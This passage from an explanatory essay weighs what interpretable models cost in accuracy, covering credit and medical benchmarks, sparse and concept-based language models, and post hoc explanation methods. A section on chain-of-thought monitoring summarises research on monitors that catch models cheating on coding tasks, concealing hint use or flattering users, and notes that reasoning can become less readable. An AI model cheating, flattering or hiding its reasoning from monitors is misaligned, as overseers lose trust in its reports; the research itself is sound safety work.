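On average, improvability was 14.4 per cent for the EBM, 6.4 per cent for RealMLP and 30.6 per cent for linear models. If the best model on a dataset has an error of 10, a model with the EBM's average improvability would have an error of 11.7, compared with 10.7 for RealMLP's average and 14.4 for the linear models'. So the EBM loses most of the time, but typically by much less than the 83 per cent figure suggests.

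The EBM also beat some black boxes. Its ensemble rated higher than the ensemble of random forests (1201) and XGBoost with default settings (1229). A firm that switched from either of those to a well-tuned EBM might well gain accuracy.

However, an ensemble of EBMs is harder to read than a single one, because the curves no longer add up exactly once several models' probabilities are averaged. With one tuned setting instead of an ensemble, the EBM's rating fell to 1236. Some of the accuracy in the headline figure therefore depends on giving up some of the readability that makes an EBM attractive.

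### Credit and medicine, dataset by dataset

Erickson and colleagues also publish scores for each dataset, which are more useful to a lender or hospital than an average that includes datasets on diamond prices and airline satisfaction. The table gives their results for ensembles of linear models and EBMs, alongside the best score by any method. Choosing the best method after seeing the results slightly overstates the black boxes' performance. For AUC, higher is better. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

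| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | Best of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (HELOC), 10,459 cases | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit, 150,000 cases | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default, 30,000 cases | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit, 1,000 cases | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Polish company bankruptcy, 5,910 cases | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
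| Diabetes diagnosis, 768 cases | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Hospital records of diabetes patients, 71,518 cases | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| Outcomes after a heart attack, 1,699 cases | Log loss | 0.589 | 0.445 | 0.430 |
| Maternal health risk, 1,014 cases | Log loss | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.405 |

In consumer credit, an EBM is only slightly less accurate than the best method. On the home-equity data, the best method correctly ranks about two more pairs per thousand than the EBM. On the two largest credit datasets, the EBM closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between the linear model and the best method. A study that used linear models as its only interpretable models would have reported an accuracy loss about ten times as large.

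A very large bank might still care about a difference of 0.002 in AUC. The gap could also be larger near the bank's own cut-off, as it was among the top-ranked quarter of cases in Bell and colleagues' experiments.

The medical results are more mixed. On the diabetes and heart-attack data, the EBM comes close to the best method. On maternal health risk, it gives the correct risk level a geometric average probability of about 57 per cent, against 67 per cent for the best black box. The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past patients and came last in the overall ranking, also beat the EBM here, with a log loss of 0.490. This may be because many of the women in the test data have near-duplicates in the training data. If so, the gap overstates the black boxes' advantage on new patients.

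The EBM does worst on some problems from physics and engineering. Its typical error in predicting how loud an aircraft wing section is in a wind tunnel was 1.9 decibels, compared with 1.1 for the best method. Such measurements contain little randomness, and the inputs interact in complicated ways. These are roughly the conditions in which simple models should perform poorly if the noise argument is right.

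The benchmark contains no criminal-justice data, and it only includes tasks where a random split between training and test data is appropriate. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 otherwise suitable datasets that didn't meet the random-split condition, including some that need a split by time. A lender trains a model on past loans to predict future ones, and the economy can change in between. The results don't show whether an EBM or a neural network would lose less accuracy in a recession.

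### Newer black boxes

The best black box has improved since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), released in May, describes a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a lender's past loans and new applications, the model predicts the outcomes of the new ones in one pass, without further training. It beats every other model on the TabArena benchmark, including tuned ensembles. A version that uses more computing time on each problem rates more than 200 Elo points above every model outside the TabPFN family, so it should win at least 76 per cent of comparisons with them. On the largest datasets the lead grows to 420 points, which implies winning about 92 per cent.

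Competitors followed quickly. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the top four single models on a later version of the TabArena leaderboard are tabular foundation models, with TabPFN-3 first. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, tested 13 models on 19 other datasets and ranked seven above TabPFN-3, with LimiX-2 first. It didn't include an EBM, and logistic regression came second to last, just above XGBoost.

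So other models now outscore the EBM more often than they did in 2025. It's less clear that their lead has grown where a duty to explain would apply. An earlier version of TabPFN had the best score on the home-equity data in the table above, beating the EBM by 0.002. If most of the remaining errors come from noise, a better network can't remove them without new information about the applicants.

### How much the choice of interpretable model matters

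Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report even larger differences between datasets. They measure performance with macro F1, which averages a model's performance over all possible outcomes, so a model can't score well by ignoring a rare one. A perfect model scores 1.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
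| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Car evaluation | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

An average over these four datasets would be almost meaningless. Logistic regression loses 0.015 on German credit and 0.616 on car evaluation. A decision tree recovers most of the loss on car evaluation, so the problem there is logistic regression, not interpretable models in general. On German credit, the tree does worse than logistic regression. The gesture phase dataset, which uses 32 numerical measurements, is the only one of the four where both standard interpretable models fail badly.

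XNNTab, proposed by Elhadri and colleagues, almost closes the gap even there. It trains a neural network, breaks its internal activity into separate features, and describes each feature with a short rule such as "unmarried, under 37 and with few years of education". The prediction is a weighted sum of the features. They call the result fully interpretable, which seems overstated, because an average decision on German credit involves 19 active features whose rules have about three conditions each, so a reader has to work through more than 50 conditions. The rules are also approximate. In the examples they list for an income dataset, each rule covers between 24 and 82 per cent of the cases that strongly activate its feature. They acknowledge that they add the rules after training and can't always find one for a feature. XNNTab is good evidence that a weighted sum of learned features can be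 accurate, but weaker evidence that people can read those features.

### Time and specialist labour

The best type of interpretable model varies, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested whether it can be predicted in advance, using 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, such as a price, the ranking was fairly stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short mathematical formula) at the top. Features of the dataset, such as how close to linear it was, helped to predict which method would do best. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most loan, diagnosis and re-arrest predictions, the researchers found no stable ranking and no useful way to predict the best method, so a developer has to try several.

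The study compares interpretable models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose against black boxes. It does find that interpretability can require extra computing time, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". Models that explicitly search for the smallest adequate set of rules or terms take significantly longer to train, while EBMs need much less extra time. In TabArena, an EBM with default settings took about 5 seconds to train per 1,000 rows, compared with 2 seconds for XGBoost and 7 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree model. A full search over settings took about 22 minutes per 1,000 rows for the EBM and 109 minutes for RealMLP.

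Skilled labour is probably the more important cost. Rudin acknowledged in 2018 that interpretable models can take considerable effort and domain expertise to build. The home-equity dataset has 23 inputs, so an EBM trained on it produces 23 curves, plus a grid for any pair of inputs it models together. Someone who understands lending has to examine each one and decide whether a strange dip reflects real behaviour, a quirk in the records or too little data. If a firm skips this work, its model is readable but unchecked. Doctors did this kind of review on a pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

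The same work can also reduce the loss of accuracy. Erickson and colleagues mostly used each dataset's columns as they were, and they note that creating better ones could change the ranking. A GAM that receives debt and income separately may miss the effect of their ratio. If an analyst adds a column for debt divided by income, the GAM can show that effect in a single readable curve. Black boxes can benefit from new columns too, but they need this one less because they can combine the inputs themselves. A benchmark without such work may therefore overstate the loss of accuracy for a bank with experienced analysts but be accurate for a small firm that has none.

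### Whether people understand the interpretable models

These studies measure accuracy on thousands of cases but mostly assume that people can easily understand the models they call readable. The study behind the INSEAD article set the limit for a readable model at seven elements, based on a theory about short-term memory. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses indirect measures of readability, such as the size of a decision tree. Kruschel and colleagues assessed readability by examining their models' graphs themselves. If people find the readable models no easier to understand, there is no benefit in accepting even a small loss of accuracy.

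Bell and colleagues did test people and, as described earlier, found no significant difference between the interpretable and black-box models. But in both the school and the housing problem, participants scored highest with black boxes, both at predicting the output and at naming the most important input. Only some participants saw explanations from SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

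Bell's team suggests that extra information can confuse people, which may be why participants misread the tree diagrams even after detailed instructions. People given less information had less to misread. The team concludes that users can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

A list of important inputs may be enough for anticipating a model's outputs, but it won't reveal a strange dip in the income curve, which a bank's risk team has to find before the model refuses anyone because of it. The applicant may never need to see the curve. The two or three inputs that lowered her score the most are probably enough for her, provided the model actually used them.

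## Measured costs in large language models

A GAM can explain a loan decision because each column in a table has a fixed meaning, so a single curve can show the effect of income. Text has no such columns. Suppose the invented lender's applicants write letters, and one writes, "I have never missed a payment." A model that adds up a separate contribution for each word would count "missed" against her just as heavily as if she had written "I have missed a payment." It could score "never" in her favor to compensate, but "never" would then add the same amount to "I have never had a job." An EBM could treat "never" and "missed" as a pair, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments contains about five billion pairs, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on more than two words.

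The output is also much larger. A credit model returns one score, while a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats this hundreds of times to write a single answer. No additive model or rule list comes close to doing this well, so researchers can't compare the best readable language model with the best black box, as TabArena did with EBMs and neural networks. Instead, they make part of a language model readable and measure how much performance it loses, or how much extra computation it needs to perform equally well.

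*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by making a model's internal steps simple enough to trace, routing its predictions through concepts that people have names for, and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

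### Circuits that a person can trace

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. Its neurons read from this list and write back to it. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, each neuron connects to every number in the list. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and an idea may be spread across many neurons.

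Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections. The team, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero:

1. Training starts with a dense network.
2. After every update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero.
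3. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survives.

A weight of zero has the same effect as no connection, so the network has less room to scatter one idea across many neurons.

To test whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well overall. When the team disabled only the components in a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that the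 model uses these circuits.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, carries the second neuron's signal to where the quotation has to close.

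Tracing a circuit can also help researchers predict a model's mistakes. One model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

But twenty tasks cover very little of what a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights make sense across all the kinds of text a model learned from. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the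 weight's effect, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent.

Of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model, 15 per cent passed their strictest test, which used ten fresh samples of text. The pass rate was 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparsity makes a large difference, but about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model still lack a short description that passes the test.

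Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that ratio, matching a dense model that cost $10,000 to train would cost between $1 million and $10 million. Part of the reason is that a sparse model's scattered weights make poor use of the fastest circuits on current chips. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on circuits designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. The team expects better software and training methods to reduce the extra compute considerably, but argues that even purpose-built chips couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones.

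Interpreting circuits by hand also takes labour. The team spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits it studied this way, which it had chosen because they looked simple.

Larger models ease the trade-off between small circuits and accurate predictions. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. If the network grows while the number of non-zero weights stays the same, the circuits get smaller and the predictions improve. The same number of connections is then spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. But the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and its training method still does calculations for all the weights that end up as zero.

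Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to use this method to train a readable frontier model or fully explain an existing one. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the hope that larger models contain similar circuits. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. These preliminary results suggest that a small sparse model might help explain how a large dense one handles a narrow task.

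### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A much less demanding approach leaves most of the network unchanged and makes only its last step readable. A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people have chosen, then makes its prediction from those scores. A model that reads letters for the lender might score "steady job" and "missed payments" and add up points for each.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs described in August 2026. They work for Guide Labs, which sells this approach, so they have a commercial interest in finding that it reduces performance only slightly.

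No list of concepts covers everything a text might need, so Steerling's concept layer divides the transformer's final internal state into three parts:

internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The company built the named part by extracting about 500 million tags from sample texts and merging them into roughly 33,000 concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus with these concepts. Steerling learns about 100,000 unnamed concepts on its own to capture what the named ones miss, and the remainder is whatever both leave out. Each part adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible next token, and the three contributions sum exactly to that token's total score.

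The machine-made concept names seem reasonably good. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept, and gave the machine-made names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept promotes most in Steerling, with an average of 3.77 out of 5.

It's harder to tell how much of each prediction passes through the named concepts. Suppose the named concepts add 2.0 points to the score for the word "refuse", the unnamed ones add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.5. Guide Labs' measure, concept contribution, counts named and unnamed concepts together:

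(2.0 + 1.5) / (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.875

The result would be the same if the named concepts added only 0.1 and the unnamed ones 3.4. Steerling's average is 0.876, rising to 0.893 after the company tuned it to follow instructions. The remainder therefore accounts for roughly 11 or 12 per cent of the total, but the other 88 or 89 per cent could come mostly from named concepts or mostly from unnamed ones. For any one token, the model can use up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones.

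Removing the remainder would have raised the measure to 1 automatically, but when Guide Labs tried this on a smaller model, it decided that the loss of capability was too large. This is direct evidence of a trade-off, although the company presents its results as a challenge to the idea that interpretability reduces capability.

The concept layer also comes after nearly all of the transformer's computation. If Steerling wrote the lender's refusal letters, the layer could show that a concept such as "loan default" had raised the score for "refuse", but not how the transformer derived that concept from the applicant's letter. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

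### What the concept layer costs

The layer takes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters. The same layer would make up about 89 per cent of a model with ten million parameters and less than 1 per cent of the largest models, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. But Guide Labs hopes to expand the list to millions of concepts. If the layer grew in proportion, a million named concepts would need roughly as many parameters as Steerling-8B has in total.

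To find out whether the loss of performance grows with scale, the company trained models with and without the layer on different amounts of compute. It fitted the best error at each budget C to a curve of the form

error = a × C^α

A more negative α means error falls faster as compute increases. For ordinary left-to-right models, adding the layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070. For models like Steerling, which fill in blanks within a block of text, it changed α from −0.053 to −0.072. Madsen and colleagues call this a "small, fixed" offset and conclude that the cost of interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

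Taken literally, these numbers imply that the penalty shrinks with scale. With every tenfold increase in compute, the models with the layer would gain about 2 per cent on the ordinary models in the left-to-right pair and about 4 per cent in the other pair, until they overtook them. The paper rejects this reading and suggests that the layer takes up so much of the smallest models that it makes them unusually bad, which makes the later improvement look steeper. The results are decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, but they don't establish that it stays constant.

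The direct comparison also covers a fairly narrow range of compute. The company says its experiments span three orders of magnitude, but the models without the layer used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 operations, and those with it used between 10^19 and 3.09 × 10^20. The two ranges overlap only between 10^19 and 10^20. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the most used by any model in the comparison. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the best curve predicted. This supports using small models to forecast larger ones, but measuring the layer's effect on error at that size would require a second 8B model without the layer.

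Instead, Guide Labs compares Steerling with other open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives their average scores in per cent. The two columns use different sets of tests, so the scores can only be compared within a column.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
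| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling's average is about 11 per cent below the average of its six peers and 23 per cent below the best of them. The 11 per cent gap fits Guide Labs' claim of "within approximately 10%". After instruction tuning, Steerling's average is 26 per cent below that of the five peers listed. Guide Labs calls both results competitive given how little compute it used, which seems generous for the result after tuning.

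Steerling leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek in the first column only because of its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without that test, it would trail both. Guide Labs gave the model extra maths training at a late stage, which raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

Some of Steerling's weaknesses may have nothing to do with interpretability. During the main training run, the company hid too much of the text that the model was learning to complete, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from their peak. The company also included too little maths and code in the training data, and later training only partly made up for this. The benchmark gap therefore combines the effects of the concept layer, less compute, different data and ordinary mistakes.

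### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the final answer. Anyone allowed to see it can read it without special tools. It is only a partial explanation, so Suzuki and Wang's inequality doesn't require it to be long. But it may not be faithful, since a model could write a sensible calculation and arrive at its answer for some other reason.

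Researchers can test for this by slipping a hint into a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. They take the cases where the hint changes the answer and check whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell this from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) included tests like this among its 13 evaluations. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

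The main score is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of true cases and clears 90 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI found that monitors did far better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Most of the leading models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning usually helped. Results were much worse on a test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

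The company also tried asking models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitor, but it helped less when the monitor could read only the reply and not the new reasoning. An auditor who can only question a model and read its answers may therefore miss quite a lot.

OpenAI identified the monitorability tax in a separate experiment. It trained a series of models whose initial training compute differed by up to a factor of 100, gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that writes a lot of reasoning can match a large one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor. A plausible explanation is that a large model can do more of its reasoning per token internally, where a monitor can't read it.

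The extra writing takes more compute every time someone uses the model. If the small model needs a quarter as much compute per token but writes eight times as many tokens, it uses twice as much compute per answer. OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a small loss of capability, because using the same compute for longer reasoning from the large model would produce slightly better answers that were harder to monitor.

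The experiment provides evidence of a real trade-off, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well. OpenAI also tested the models on the same kinds of task it had trained them on, and didn't account for how long they took to answer.

Making a model more capable doesn't reliably make its reasoning more or less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models on different mixtures of tasks and tracked both their ability and their monitorability, or how informative their reasoning was. In some areas, monitorability fell as ability rose. Their four-billion-parameter model reached a peak monitorability score of 0.54 after training on maths, code and science, and 0.63 when they added instruction-following exercises. Training on science alone made its reasoning slightly less informative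 on science questions and much less informative on code.

These results suggest that developers can sometimes improve both by choosing better training data. They are less reassuring about faithfulness, because Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the question, and did not find that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. A monitor can therefore get better at spotting a hint even if the reasoning has no more influence on the answer.

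Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less informative by accident. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising what a model wrote in its reasoning had this effect. A rule that punished companies for embarrassing reasoning could do the same if they responded by training their models to write something more acceptable.

### Comparing the three prices

| Approach | What a person can read | Measured price | Largest test |
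|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | The internal steps for a few simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and in use | Tens of millions of non-zero weights, on Python code |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to the score of a token | Average benchmark score about 11 per cent below peers with more training compute | Eight billion parameters |
| Written reasoning | What the model writes before it answers | More compute per answer, or slightly lower capability | Leading models of 2025 for monitoring, a purpose-built series for the tax |

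The approaches with less overhead reveal less of the computation. Weight-sparse transformers come closest to the definition of an inherently interpretable model, because a person can follow a whole circuit from input to output, but they also have by far the most overhead. Steerling's concept layer makes only the last step readable, and written reasoning leaves the network as opaque as before. The concept layer's low overhead is therefore not evidence that a fully readable language model would have low overhead too.

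The trade-offs also arise at different times. A developer pays for training once, although a sparse model remains expensive to run. Any loss of quality in a model like Steerling affects every answer. The monitorability tax is more flexible because a company could use the large model with little reasoning for routine work and pay for longer reasoning from a smaller model when a mistake would be serious. OpenAI's follow-up questions are more flexible still, because a company can ask them only about the answers that worry it.

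None of these results comes from the largest models of late 2026. The sparse models are the furthest from them, and Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to reach that size. Steerling performs like open models from 2023 and 2024, so applying its results to today's leading models is a long extrapolation. The research on written reasoning is the closest, because OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking and other models then in use, though newer models have since replaced them. OpenAI also found that further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, didn't noticeably harm monitorability, but it examined only two large training runs and warned that much larger ones might have a different effect.

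Premise A1 of the accuracy claim has much better support for language models than for credit scores, at least if "interpretable" means that a person can follow the whole computation. A lender could still explain decisions based on letters if it used a language model only to find the number of missed payments in a letter, then applied its two-input formula. A clerk could check that number against the letter without knowing anything about the network.

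## Explaining a black box without changing it

A firm could avoid losing accuracy by keeping its most accurate model and using a separate method to explain each decision. The accuracy claim therefore needs premise A2, that such post hoc explanations are not good enough. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations listing a few decisive facts appeal to businesses because they don't limit a model's complexity or require the firm to disclose the model.

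The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. The invented lender is a good test case for them because anyone can read its formula, although this also means it doesn't need them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain one refusal, a computer:

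1. makes many altered copies of the applicant's file
2. runs the black box on each copy
3. gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original
4. fits a simple formula to the black box's outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.

The chosen formula has the lowest value of

(weighted error in reproducing the black box) + (penalty for complexity)

On the lender's formula, LIME should come close to 0.625 points per thousand of income and −35 per missed payment, because the model is already a weighted sum. When a model is curved, LIME's result depends on the neighbourhood the analyst chooses, which determines how much each copy counts. Suppose a black box takes off 10 points for the first missed payment and 60 for the second. If the copies that count all have one or two missed payments, LIME gives a penalty of 60 points per missed payment. If they are spread evenly over none,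 one and two, it gives 35. The copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty this sampling adds.

LIME can still be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host", which a developer could not have learned from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class.

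### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and reveals the facts about a person one at a time. It credits each fact with the change in the expected prediction when that fact is revealed. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. If a black box subtracts 20 points only when low income and missed payments occur together, whichever fact is revealed last is assigned the full 20-point deduction, and averaging assigns 10 points to each. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value and use it to divide a team's winnings among its members.

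For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the calculation is short:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 40,000 and an average of 0.5 missed payments. Then:

- the average score is 600 + 0.625 × 40 − 35 × 0.5 = 607.5
- income contributes 0.625 × (32 − 40) = −5
- missed payments contribute −35 × (2 − 0.5) = −52.5
- the total is 607.5 − 5 − 52.5 = 550, the applicant's actual score.

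Her income added 20 points earlier, but now it takes off 5. Both figures are correct, because the first compares her with someone who earns nothing and the second compares her with the average applicant.

American credit rules leave a similar choice open. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests that a lender can compare a refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. If those who only just passed have an average income of 24,000 and one missed payment, their score is 580. Compared with them, her missed payments lower her score by 35 points and her income raises it by 5. Her income would be a reason for refusal if the lender compared her with all applicants instead.

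Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of contributions satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only after someone has decided how to value a prediction when some inputs are unknown, so it doesn't prove that SHAP finds the one right explanation.

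That decision can bring back the false explanation about the applicant's address. Suppose her file includes her district, which the formula ignores, and people there miss more payments. As Lundberg and Lee define SHAP, revealing her district lowers her expected score, so SHAP assigns some of the blame to her address. They also describe a simplification that treats the inputs as independent, which assigns her address none. If someone accuses the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood, the first version will support the accusation and the second will support the lender.

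### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing how the model works. Everything that the statement doesn't mention is assumed to stay the same. One of their examples is a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such statements, a computer searches for an altered file that gets the desired result with the smallest total change:

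total change = sum over the inputs of (size of change / typical spread of that input)

Dividing by the spread puts thousands of pounds and missed payments on a common scale.

As described earlier, the refused applicant would be approved with one fewer missed payment, which gives a score of 585, or with an income of 80,000, which gives exactly 580. The lender can confirm both by running the formula again. Which change is smaller depends on the scale. If each change is divided by the typical spread, and that spread is 12,000 for income and one for missed payments, the income change counts as 4 and the payment change as 1. Wachter's team measures spread by the median distance from the median, which is zero if more than half of applicants have never missed a payment. The lender would then have to choose another scale, because it can't divide by zero.

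The statement about missed payments gives the applicant a reason to check her record, and grounds for a challenge if the lender has confused her with someone else. If she did miss both payments, she can't undo that. The income statement gives her a target, but few people can more than double their earnings, and it doesn't mention the missed payments, which took the most points off her score. A lender that doesn't want its records examined could truthfully send only the income statement.

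Barocas and colleagues argue that this choice gives decision-makers a new kind of power. They point out that a lender also sets interest rates, so it could tell an applicant how to qualify for the loan that earns the lender the most. Following the advice can also backfire, because a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets her length of employment, which a real model may also count. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which would help. The EU's Court of Justice has since pointed to counterfactuals as one possible way to explain an automated credit decision.

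A counterfactual can also miss discrimination. Wachter's team trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network would have predicted an average grade for one Black student if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28. The same network assessed white students, but their counterfactuals changed only the exam score. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but race may still have affected it when the counterfactual leaves race unchanged.

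### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin's more basic objection is that an explanation which always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation worth having alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concede much of this, saying that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model.

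Anyone who knows the average score and the averages of the two inputs can reconstruct the lender's whole formula from the SHAP values for one refusal. Dividing each SHAP value by the applicant's difference from the average gives that input's weight, which is 0.625 (−5 ÷ −8) for the first and −35 (−52.5 ÷ 1.5) for the second.

But the objection, like Suzuki and Wang's theorem, doesn't apply to partial explanations. Suppose the lender switches to a neural network with hundreds of inputs and tells the applicant that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. The lender can confirm this by running the network again with that change. The statement can be exactly true, but it can't replace the network because it covers only this applicant.

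Rudin also argues that if an explanation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This is right if nobody knows which cases are in that 10 per cent. The firm can often find out, because it can compare the explanation's output with the model's for the applicant in question and withhold the explanation if they differ. The applicant can't make this comparison. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation's reasons may differ from the model's, as with the false explanation about her address.

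An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two copies of a photograph, one highlighting the parts a network used as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the parts it used as evidence for a transverse flute. The two look almost the same. They show where the network found its evidence but not how it used that evidence. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends," which seems sensible, though these terms fit LIME's formulas better than they fit a counterfactual that the firm has checked.

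### Turning explanations back into predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much explanations convey about a model. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses each input, someone should be able to make predictions with it. For SHAP, they plotted each input's contributions against its values, averaged them into a curve, and predicted new cases by adding up the values from the curves. They did much the same with LIME and with two methods that produce curves directly, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. They tested four types of black-box model on 13 real datasets.

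The table gives their AUC for predicting the real outcome on the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The black-box figure is an average over the four types.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
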